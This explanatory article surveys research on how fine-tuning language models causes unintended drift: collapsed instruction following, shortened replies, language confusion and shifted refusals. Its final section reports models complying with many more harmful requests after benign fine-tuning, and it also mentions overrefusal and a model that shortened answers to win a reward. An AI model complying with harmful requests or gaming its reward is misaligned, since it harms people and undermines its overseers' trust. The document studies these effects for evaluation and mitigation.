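# Detecting unintended changes in how language models follow instructions after fine-tuning

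## What does fine-tuning change besides its target?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards to change a chosen behaviour. Companies use it to teach a general model the facts of a field or the conventions of a particular job. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that produce all the model's other answers, so it can also change answers that nobody meant to change.

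In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, on short answers to factual questions about recent biomedical articles. Before and after the training, they asked it to write a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, asking the friend to vote. Before training, the model wrote a 155-word letter with no capitals. Afterwards, its whole reply was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

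### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible one. This training makes the model knowledgeable and fluent but does not teach it to answer requests. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", such a model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable answers, so it gives the name and stops.

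Even then, the model receives one long string of tokens. Code called the chat template turns a conversation into that string, adding special markers to show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. The first message may be a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator of a service and is normally invisible to the user. It can state today's date, for example, or ask for replies in the style of a pirate.

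Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen pairs of prompts and answers. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in an example answer, given the tokens before it. Trainers usually leave the prompt tokens out of this calculation, so the model learns to predict only the answers. It learns their length and manner as well as their content, because the procedure doesn't distinguish the fact a trainer wants to teach from incidental features such as brevity.

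Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix $W$ it trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model then uses $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the method learns as well as full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction datasets, given the right settings. LoRA can still change old behaviour, because the added term acts on every prompt. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, scores on five general tests fell by an average of 13.7 points after LoRA and 28.1 after full fine-tuning. LoRA also learned only a third as much of the new material, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

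Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the update makes similar answers more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is correct. Many trainers add a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a frozen earlier copy. Lambert calls that copy the reference model. The term is just as useful for supervised fine-tuning, where it means the model before the training under study.

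### A definition of collateral drift

Collateral drift is a change, relative to the reference model, in how the fine-tuned model responds to untargeted instructions, that is, to requests or constraints that nobody meant the fine-tuning to affect. To put a number on it, one needs the reference model $p_0$, the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$, a collection $R$ of prompts outside the target task, and a scoring function $s(x,y)$ that grades answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Drift in score is then

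$$\Delta_s = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,s(x,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,s(x,y)\Big],$$

which is the average grade after the training minus the average grade before it, on the same prompts. For the lowercase request, $s$ could be 1 for an answer without capitals and 0 for any other.

Such a score measures only what its author thought to check. The one-sentence reply about voting fails the lowercase test only because the P in "Please" is capitalized. If the model had written "please", the grade would have stayed at 1 and would not have shown that the letter to a friend was missing.

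The alternative is to compare the two models' probabilities directly, without grading answers. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the first model, divides the probability the first model gave each answer by the probability the second model gave it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

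The divergence is zero when the models behave identically and grows as their behaviour differs more. Suppose the reference model opens a letter with a lowercase word nine times in ten, and the fine-tuned model does so five times in ten. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 if the reference model comes first in the formula and 0.51 if it comes second. The order matters because the formula averages over the first model's answers. Putting the reference model first makes the measure most sensitive to behaviour that the fine-tuned model has lost, while putting the fine-tuned model first makes it most sensitive to new behaviour that the reference model rarely showed.

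In *SAFE-DRIFT*, a method for choosing training examples, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) define "off-target drift" as this divergence with the reference model first, averaged over the prompts in $R$. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues instead use the term "spillover" and measure it as half the average squared change in a model's outputs, a definition that also applies to non-language models.

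An inequality connects the two kinds of measurement. Jung and colleagues show that the average increase in the probability of any set of unwanted answers, such as all those containing an insult, cannot exceed $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the average divergence. If $D$ is 0.02, the increase is at most ten percentage points. A large divergence does not imply a large increase in unwanted answers, since it may reflect only a new choice of words. The inequality requires the divergence over whole answers, which accumulates token by token. The average per token is easier to measure, but it is smaller and cannot be substituted for $D$.

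### Lost knowledge, lost compliance, changed defaults

A lower score on a test of general ability does not reveal what has gone wrong. The model may have lost a fact or skill, but this is hard to establish because a model can fail to produce something it still holds. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training on a second task reduced accuracy on the first from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half recovered. Retraining would not have restored those facts if they had been lost, so the researchers concluded that the knowledge had survived.

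*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tracked forgetting for longer. A model learned details about invented people, then trained only on a new set of people. With one choice of new data, recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again. Recall then declined slowly and permanently. Only this last decline is lost knowledge in the strict sense, but a single accuracy measurement taken during the collapse would suggest catastrophic forgetting.

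After fine-tuning, a model can also keep its knowledge but stop following the prompt's instructions. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) separated this fault from lost knowledge by scoring tasks with and without the instruction. Over a series of fine-tunings, accuracy on the knowledge alone rose by 1.93 on average, while accuracy under instructions fell. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model specialised for programming may answer a question about the US president and then add code, which makes the answer hard for a grading program to extract.

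Ordinary accuracy figures count replies that the grader cannot parse as errors, so lost compliance is easily mistaken for lost ability. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the share of replies that Shi and colleagues could not parse rose from 6% to 45% after fine-tuning. They also ran a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in which the model writes nothing and the grader takes the option with the highest probability as its answer. Across six combinations of model and subject matter, that score changed by an average of 0.4 points. The same models lost 44.9 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. MMLU covers only some kinds of knowledge, but such a large gap would be hard to explain if the models had lost the facts themselves.

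Fine-tuning can also change a model's defaults, such as how long it writes when nobody specifies a length, which language it uses, and how formal it sounds. Awasthi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names gave it a broader nineteenth-century persona and changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds. Such a change may annoy users, but it violates no instruction, so a test built from explicit constraints won't detect it.

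Whether a behavior is a default or a matter of compliance depends on the prompt. Answering a French question in English is a changed default, unless the operator's system prompt asks for replies in the user's language, in which case it is a failure to comply. One reply can also show both faults. In the sentence about voting, the capital P breaks a stated rule. The sentence is also only eight words long, and few people would call it a letter, although the prompt set no length.

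### Which changes count as harm

Some unintended changes are improvements. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a model on empathetic conversations to make it better at emotional support. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose by six to eight percentage points, depending on how they had selected the conversations, and its MMLU score also rose.

A broader study found nearly as many gains as losses. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming, and tracked fifteen aspects of their behaviour, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and instruction following. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and aspect had moved in the positive direction, 30 had moved in the negative direction, and two had not changed. The average change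 was about five percentage points, ignoring direction. If direction had been counted, much of that change would have cancelled out in the average.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish improvements from damage, which limits its use as a safeguard. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty on divergence from the reference model, the strongest version roughly halved the average drift, from 4.7 to 2.3 points, but it reduced improvements as well as damage. Jung and colleagues varied how much drift their method would tolerate. Looser limits tended to go with worse results outside the target in a medical experiment, but with better ones in an emotional-support experiment.

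So someone has to decide which behaviors to protect, and that decision is often implicit in the scoring. On a test of social stereotypes, Jung and colleagues treat the smallest change from the reference model in either direction as the best result, so a model that had become less prejudiced would score badly. On truthfulness, they count a higher score as better. Both choices are defensible, but the first favors preserving the old model's behavior and the second favors improving it. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) proposes fixing a "behavioral drift budget" before training starts. Such a budget limits how much the model's behavior may change but doesn't specify which changes would be objectionable.

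### Why a test on the target task cannot show it

The usual check on a fine-tuned model is to test it on target data held out from training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot measure changes in behaviour outside the target task, because the test prompts come from the same narrow source as the training data. Two models fine-tuned to answer biomedical questions would get the same score if they answered every such question identically, even if they behaved quite differently on all other prompts.

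Fine-tuning can improve a model on its target task while making it much worse at following instructions. After biomedical training, SmolLM3's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 71% to 9%. Someone who checked only the biomedical result would have missed this drop and could have released the model. Jung and colleagues observe that researchers typically judge methods for selecting training data on the target task alone.

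Drift can even raise the target score. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) trained a model on one-sentence news summaries and scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. The score rose by 8.2 points. The model's summaries also shrank from 150 characters to about 70, close to the length of the reference summaries, so part of the gain came from adopting the one-sentence format. The model's score on general tasks fell.

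Prompts from the target task give some information about damage elsewhere if one compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the reference model's instead of with the correct answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the two models on the new task predicts how much the fine-tuned model forgets of its old ones. Lambert puts the fit at an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger divergence did not lead to more forgetting.

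Even a reliable forecast of this kind would predict only how much the model forgets, not which behaviours change, such as whether it now ignores requests for lowercase or has begun to answer in another language. To find such changes, a developer has to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the reference model's on prompts from outside the target task. The weak point of this comparison is the choice of prompts. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can understate the drift if the prompt set leaves out some behaviour worth preserving.

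## How do answer length, format and language change?

The training that reduced SmolLM3's letter to one sentence was part of a larger experiment by Shi and colleagues on three open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which have three to four billion weights each. They trained one copy of each model on biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models, and another copy on technical documents about energy and engineering. They trained each of the six copies on 9,600 pairs of questions and short answers, using each pair once, in 300 updates of 32 pairs, which is short by the standards of the field.

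All six models became much worse at following instructions. Their IFEval scores fell by an average of 44.9 points. The losses ranged from 33 points for Qwen3-4B to 62 for SmolLM3, both after biomedical training. The researchers used only 120 of IFEval's prompts, so differences of two or three points between models mean little, but the choice of prompts cannot explain losses this large.

### Short replies and broken constraints

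After fine-tuning, the median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Solutions to mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42, and answers to BIG-Bench Hard reasoning problems from 122 to 54. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The models learned to give short answers from the training data and did so even for requests unrelated to biomedicine or engineering.

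The breakdown by type of constraint shows that failed word counts don't account for most of the IFEval losses. Replies of 20 words do fail prompts that demand 300, but the models also break other kinds of constraint. The table gives the percentage of constraints that the models met, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject. Its last column gives the results for a remedy described below.

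| Constraint | Instructions per model | Original model | After ordinary fine-tuning | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words, sentences, paragraphs) | 32 | 59.4 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Format (sections, lists, JSON) | 36 | 89.8 | 35.2 | 90.7 |
| Required opening or ending | 13 | 89.7 | 12.8 | 88.5 |
| Required content (placeholders, postscript) | 12 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 94.4 |
| Combinations (repeat the prompt, give two answers) | 16 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 60.4 |
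| Response language | 5 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84.1 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| Keywords | 44 | 81.8 | 50.8 | 78.4 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 86.9 |

Compliance with length rules fell by only 11 points, no doubt partly because some of them set a maximum. It fell most where the prompt asked for something extra that a terse reply leaves out, such as a postscript, a fixed closing phrase or a second answer. It held up best for punctuation rules, which a model can often satisfy by leaving something out, such as commas. Compliance with letter-case rules fell by 20 points, even though writing 20 words in lowercase is no harder than writing 190, so brevity cannot be the whole explanation. The models had also begun to disregard rules that a short answer could easily have met.

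The rise in unparseable replies accounts for much, but not all, of the accuracy lost on BIG-Bench Hard. Among the replies that the grading program could read, the share of correct ones also fell, from 76% to 64%. The test's prompts include worked examples that reason step by step, and a model that has stopped writing out its steps may get more problems wrong.

Shi and colleagues compared 60 fine-tuned models, produced by ordinary fine-tuning and nine alternatives to it, and found that the more a model's replies had shrunk, the more accuracy it had lost. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.77 and 0.84 on three tests. On individual IFEval prompts that the original model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed 20% of the time when their reply was about as long as the original and 70% of the time when it was less than a quarter as long.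 They also failed 49% of the time when the reply had grown by more than a quarter, so failures were more common whether replies became much shorter or longer.

These figures pool models trained in different ways, and they don't show that shortening an answer causes it to fail. A change in length may just be the easiest symptom to see. It is still useful to check, because a developer can compare the median length of replies before and after training without a grader. An unchanged length doesn't rule out damage, though. With one of the training methods, mathematics solutions stayed at their original length but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points.

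### Replaying the model's own answers

The researchers hypothesised from these results that fitting short answers changes how the model behaves in assistant turns, the parts of a conversation it writes as the assistant, inside the markers of the chat template. If so, the best way to prevent the damage should be to hold the model's behaviour steady only in those turns.

Their method, InstructReplay, starts before the fine-tuning. They took 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation, and discarded the answers that came with them. The original model then answered each prompt once, in up to 512 tokens, and they saved its answers. During fine-tuning, every update combined 32 question-answer pairs from the new subject with 32 of the saved answers. On the new pairs the model learned in the usual way. On the saved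 answers it paid a penalty wherever its predictions for the next token differed from those of a frozen copy of the original model. The quantity to minimise was

$$\mathcal{L}_D+0.25\;\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\Big[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the ordinary loss on the new subject, $r$ is a general prompt, $z$ is the original model's saved answer and $z_{<t}$ is the part of that answer before token $t$. The finished model needs neither the frozen copy nor the saved answers.

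The average decline across five general tests, counting gains as zero, shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models learned as many new facts as before. Replies to IFEval prompts returned to 85% of their original length.

A remedy can work for reasons its inventors didn't expect, so the controls matter more here than the main result. Each control applies a penalty of the same weight in a different place or form.

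| What the penalty protects | IFEval change | Reply length (original = 1) | Mean decline on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 |
| Predictions on the new subject's answers | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 |
| Free text written without a chat template | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| Other authors' answers to the general prompts | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers, single tokens as targets | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
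| The model's own answers, full predictions as targets | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 |

Protecting predictions on the new subject's answers barely helped IFEval scores. Fine-tuning pushes the model to change its predictions at those same positions, so the two goals conflict. There were also only about a tenth as many of these positions, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to their location and how much to their small number.

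In the free-text control, the original model wrote from only a start-of-text marker, with no request to respond to. The researchers cut each sample to the same number of tokens as the matching saved answer, so the amount of text cannot explain the 14-point drop in the IFEval score. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but the control changes two things at once. Free text lacks both the chat template and requests such as translating a sentence or writing a function, and the experiment does not show which absence caused the drop.

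The control with other authors' answers shows that an assistant turn alone is not enough to keep the decline small. It used the same prompts and template as the matching control with the model's own answers, but took its answers from the public dataset, and its average decline was more than twice as large. It also caused some drift of its own in SmolLM3. About half of the dataset's academic answers opened with an empty pair of markers for hidden reasoning, and after training on them, SmolLM3 gave a probability of about 0.3 to opening its answers to MMLU questions the same way. Its MMLU score fell by 18 points in one subject and 12 in the other. When the researchers removed the empty markers and trained again, SmolLM3 no longer opened its answers this way, but its MMLU score did not recover, and they could not say why.

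The choice of target made little difference, as the mathematics suggests. At a given position, the penalty on full predictions gives a gradient on the model's raw scores proportional to $p_\theta-p_0$, the difference between the two models' predictions. Training on a single saved token $z_t$ gives a gradient proportional to $p_\theta-e_{z_t}$, where $e_{z_t}$ puts all the probability on that token. Because the original model drew the token from $p_0$, the two gradients are the same on average, but the single-token gradient is noisier.

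The controls therefore support a slightly narrower claim than the one about assistant turns, namely that a model keeps its general behaviour best when training includes its own earlier answers in conversation. The numbers in the middle of the table are less certain than those at its ends. On a combined score of new facts learned minus general decline, the advantage over free text was statistically clear in four of the six settings, and the advantage over other authors' answers in two. The replayed prompts also resemble the tests, since both contain mathematics, code and explicit instructions. Shi and colleagues did not test whether replay protects behaviour that the replayed prompts don't cover, such as refusing harmful requests.

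### Larger models and different losses

Instruction following also fell much more than knowledge when *SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches documents and the model answers from them. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the training sets, CRAG, includes questions that the documents do not settle, so the model must learn not to answer them. After full fine-tuning on CRAG, the model's IFEval accuracy fell from 71.9% to 45.1%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 72.2%. With LoRA, IFEval accuracy fell almost as much, to 48.8%.

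Knowledge tests are a poor guide to other abilities, though. After full fine-tuning on a second retrieval dataset, the same model's MMLU score stayed within a point of its original value, but its success rate on a programming test dropped from 80% to 46%. Fine-tuning can therefore harm abilities other than instruction following.

A language model predicts a next token at every position in the text it reads, including the user's question and the retrieved documents. The remedy, SelfAug, adds a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, when the fine-tuned model's predictions on the prompt drift from the original model's. It needs no general prompts. With LoRA, SelfAug raised the IFEval score to 62.1%, recovering somewhat more than half of the loss, and the model scored slightly better on CRAG than with LoRA alone.

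This result is in tension with the InstructReplay controls, because SelfAug recovers a good part of the loss while replaying only material from the new task and no general conversations. One difference is that SelfAug constrains the prompt, where the training objective doesn't compete with the constraint, while the control that failed constrained the answers. Retrieved documents are also long, so the penalty covers many more positions than it would in 30-token answers. Replaying assistant turns may give more complete protection, but it may not be the only method that works.

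Larger models did not consistently lose less when Huang and colleagues repeated the LoRA training on CRAG at five sizes. The IFEval loss was 12 points for 3 billion weights, 23 for 7 billion, 34 for 14 billion, 17 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. The model's family seems to matter at least as much as its size. Llama-3-8B, close in size to the main model, lost only 5 points from the same training set. The training data matters too. Raising the average length of the training prompts from 2,000 tokens to 8,000 lowered IFEval accuracy after training from 58% to 50%. Training on mathematics and programming, which the model already did well, caused only a small decline but hardly improved its performance on those tasks.

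A third study contradicts the division between instructions and knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on facts about invented authors, on chemistry questions, and on instructions in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. Replies became shorter in this study too. After training on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's average reply to an IFEval prompt dropped from 1,721 characters to 572. But its IFEval score fell by only 9.4 points, while its MMLU score fell by 19.6. The table compares some of the results from full fine-tuning.

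| Study | Model | Training material | IFEval change | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Engineering facts | −43.3 | +1.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Biomedical facts | −33.3 | +2.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Questions with documents | −26.8 | −2.0 |
| Prashant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Invented authors | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| Prashant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Chemistry | −17.6 | −17.3 |
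| Prashant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Invented authors | −21.7 | −3.6 |

Two experiments that taught new facts to nearly the same model differ in how much damage they found and where they found it. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Shi and colleagues made one pass over their data at a fixed learning rate, the number that sets the size of each update. Prashant and colleagues made up to five passes, tried six learning rates, and kept the version that did best on the new task, a choice that may well favour heavier training. The two groups may also have started from different releases of Qwen3-4B and scored MMLU differently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved. A stable MMLU score after one fine-tuning run therefore doesn't justify skipping the test after the next.

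There is direct evidence that the learning rate, at least, matters. When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the invented authors with a deliberately small rate, IFEval rose by 3 points instead of falling by 9, but accuracy on the new task reached only 66% instead of 84%. Their method, FINCH, is meant to avoid this loss of accuracy by changing the rate from one update to the next.

The argument for it begins with the training loss $L$ on the current batch, which is large when the model finds the examples surprising. The gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the update, cannot be larger than a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. The update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate $\eta$, and a bounded change in the weights can only change the model's predictions on old tasks by a bounded amount. One update can therefore raise the loss on old tasks by at most

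$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L}+C_2\,\eta^2L,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. With a fixed rate, this ceiling is highest early in training, when the new material is most surprising. FINCH sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which keeps the ceiling level. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate.

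A ceiling does not predict how much a model will forget, and the researchers do not claim that theirs is tight. They also derived it for a simpler training algorithm than the one they used. The case for FINCH therefore rests mostly on experiments, and their results are good. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B learned the new facts about the invented authors as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, and its IFEval and MMLU scores both stayed within a point of their starting values. When trained on chemistry, it still lost 4.4 points on IFEval. The researchers report output lengths only for ordinary fine-tuning, so it remains unclear whether FINCH also keeps replies long.

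LoRA doesn't always preserve instruction following better than full fine-tuning. It did in the InstructReplay experiments, but when Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Galician, the model's IFEval score fell by 46 points with LoRA and 25 with full fine-tuning.

### When the answer is there but the format is not

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) took some care to distinguish lost format from lost ability. They taught models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to write out their reasoning in Greek. The models have 21 to 36 billion weights but use only about 4 billion per token. The training data contained 118,092 examples, overwhelmingly in Greek, half of which included explicit reasoning.

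Every test prompt asked for a particular final line. The original Qwen model left it out of 3% of its answers to Greek mathematics questions and almost never left it out elsewhere. The fine-tuned version left it out of 24% of its answers overall. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 92.9% to 83.3% after fine-tuning, but among answers that ended with the requested line, the two versions scored 96.0% and 95.8%. This suggests that the missing line accounts for most of the drop. On commonsense questions, a gap of four points remained after the same correction, so format does not explain everything. The questions on which a model includes the final line may also be easier, which would bias the comparison.

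The fault was far worse in OpenAI's Gpt-OSS. Before the researchers gave it extra training on format, it omitted the line in 70% of its Greek answers but in only 5% of its answers to English questions. A developer who checked the format only in English would have found little wrong.

Such rates also vary a good deal by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Qwen version three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the requested line was missing from 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. A single training run can therefore show that a model has a format problem, but not how large a problem the training recipe tends to cause.

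The project also provides a counterexample on length. One Qwen version's median reasoning fell from 1,010 words to 150, yet it answered 72.9% of questions correctly, the same as the original. These were reasoning notes, not finished answers, and the original wrote a thousand words even on easy questions. When the original text contains padding, a model can lose most of it without harm. But when a user requests a letter, the length is part of what they want.

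### Words in the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes insert a foreign word into an answer or switch languages altogether, which researchers call language confusion. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show Llama-3.1-8B answering a Korean prompt in Korean with a few Ukrainian words mixed in. They call the position of the first token in a wrong language the confusion point. At that position, the model's likely next tokens include candidates from more than one language, and it picks one in a wrong language.

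Locating the fault this precisely lets developers intervene there without changing the rest of the answer. The Language Confusion Gate suppresses unsuitable tokens while the model is writing, without changing any weights. TLPO instead trains the model. It takes the 16 most probable tokens at the confusion point, extends each by three more tokens to see which language results, and raises the probability of the acceptable ones while lowering that of the others. The extension is necessary because a single character in some scripts takes several tokens.

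Even this small correction affected tokens it didn't target. In a test with 100 prompts, the researchers adjusted eight candidate tokens at each confusion point, three of them in a wrong language, and the probabilities of other wrong-language tokens also fell. They suspect that the model has internal components tied to particular languages. If that is right, it would also explain how training could accidentally shift the language of many answers at once.

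The measured rate of language confusion depends heavily on whether words or whole answers are counted. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion weights and four target languages (Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese), 99.9% of words were acceptable before any training, but only 96.7% of answers were free of errors, because a single wrong word counts against the whole answer. These figures don't count English words as errors, since English abbreviations and technical terms are normal in all four languages. If any English word counts as an error, the share of error-free answers drops to 63.3%.

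Whether supervised fine-tuning appears to reduce language mixing depends on whether the scoring rule counts English as an error. Choo and colleagues trained the models on instructions and answers in the target languages to keep them from using other languages. The share of clean answers rose from 96.7% to 99.1% when English was treated as neutral, but fell from 63.3% to 47.2% when it counted as an error. The fine-tuned models' accuracy on ten other tests is identical to the second decimal under both rules, so these appear to be the same trained models scored twice. In that case, the training removed stray words from third languages but introduced more English. The researchers attribute the fall to the instability of enforcing strict language constraints through supervised training. That explanation would be odd if the training was the same under both rules, and the composition of the training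 answers seems at least as likely a cause.

The training also lowered average accuracy on the ten tests from 58.4% to 50.7%. Accuracy on a test of instruction following dropped by about ten points in the target languages and by nearly nine in English. TLPO left average accuracy almost unchanged when English was neutral. Under the strict rule, it produced the largest share of clean answers, 77.6%, but its accuracy fell by two points.

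Training a model to avoid language confusion can also shorten its answers. The researchers tried a reinforcement learning method that gave the model a reward of +1 for an answer free of language confusion and −1 for any other. The answers became shorter and shorter as training went on, and the researchers dropped the method from their comparison. The model probably learned to give short answers because they have fewer places where a word in the wrong language could appear, so they were more likely to earn the reward.

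### Reasoning that stays in Greek

The Greek project produced a clearer case of lost compliance. Before training, the original Qwen model did not reason in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions. It reasoned in a mixture based on English and then gave its answer. The training was meant to change that default so that Greek users could read the reasoning, and the released models reason in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions.

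An early version overshot. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos explicitly instructed it to reason in English, it failed to do so on all 1,000 items. It could still reason in English, and did so 99% of the time when the question was in English, but the question's language alone now determined the language of its reasoning, regardless of the instruction. The model would have scored nearly full marks on a test consisting only of Greek questions and English questions, because exposing the fault requires a prompt that asks for reasoning in a different language from the question's.

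The researchers then retrained on examples in which the reasoning always matched the language of the question. This fixed the default in both directions, but an explicit instruction to think in English still worked less than half the time. Reinforcement learning added nine percentage points, short of the target they had set in advance. The same reinforcement learning worked much better on another side effect of fine-tuning, cutting the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%.

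### How much of this applies to narrow training?

Both language studies used training data in the languages they tested, and both aimed to change the model's output language. They show that such training can have side effects on language, but not that a company fine-tuning a model on, say, English insurance claims should expect it to start answering French customers in English. The Galician experiment doesn't settle that either, because its training was also multilingual and its IFEval scores measure whether the models met the constraints, not which language they wrote in.

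The InstructReplay experiment tests the question directly, but on a very small scale. Its training data contained facts about biomedicine and engineering and taught nothing about language. Five of its IFEval instructions named a language for the reply, and the original models followed all of them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the six models followed these instructions 10 out of 30 times. With replay of their own answers, they followed them 25 times, though the translation tasks that made up a fifth of the replayed prompts may have helped.

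A fall from 100% to 33% is hard to dismiss, but the 30 cases are the same five instructions given to six related models, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent observations would. The scores also do not show how the replies failed. Some may have been in English, and others may have been too short or garbled for the grading program to identify their language. All five prompts named the reply language, so none tested the more common situation in which a user writes in French and expects a reply in French.

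## How do refusals shift, and in which direction?

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can cause a model to start complying with harmful requests, or to start declining harmless ones, which researchers call overrefusal.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Then they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. They suggested that the model might forget its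 safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against its earlier training to be harmless.

Later studies found the same effect in newer models, but not with every dataset and not always in the same direction. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same two collections, and it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. The log of OpenAI's fine-tuning service listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect the company had added safeguards. Results from a commercial service therefore mix the effects of training with those of whatever else the company does alongside it. Open models avoid this problem because researchers control the whole process.

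### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They measured harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests that a model at least partly fulfils, as judged by an LLM. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by ten percentage points or more. The table covers seven of the eight open models, each trained with LoRA three times on each dataset. The last two medians were calculated from the study's list of individual runs.

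| Training data | Content | Runs with weakened refusals | Median change in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday requests | 21 of 21 | +22 |
| Dolly | Everyday requests | 18 of 21 | +22 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming requests | 15 of 21 | +15 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 3 of 21 | 0 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −1 |

All three GSM8K runs that weakened refusals were on the same model, OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Nobody has explained this exception, but it means a developer cannot skip the refusal test just because the training data are arithmetic problems.

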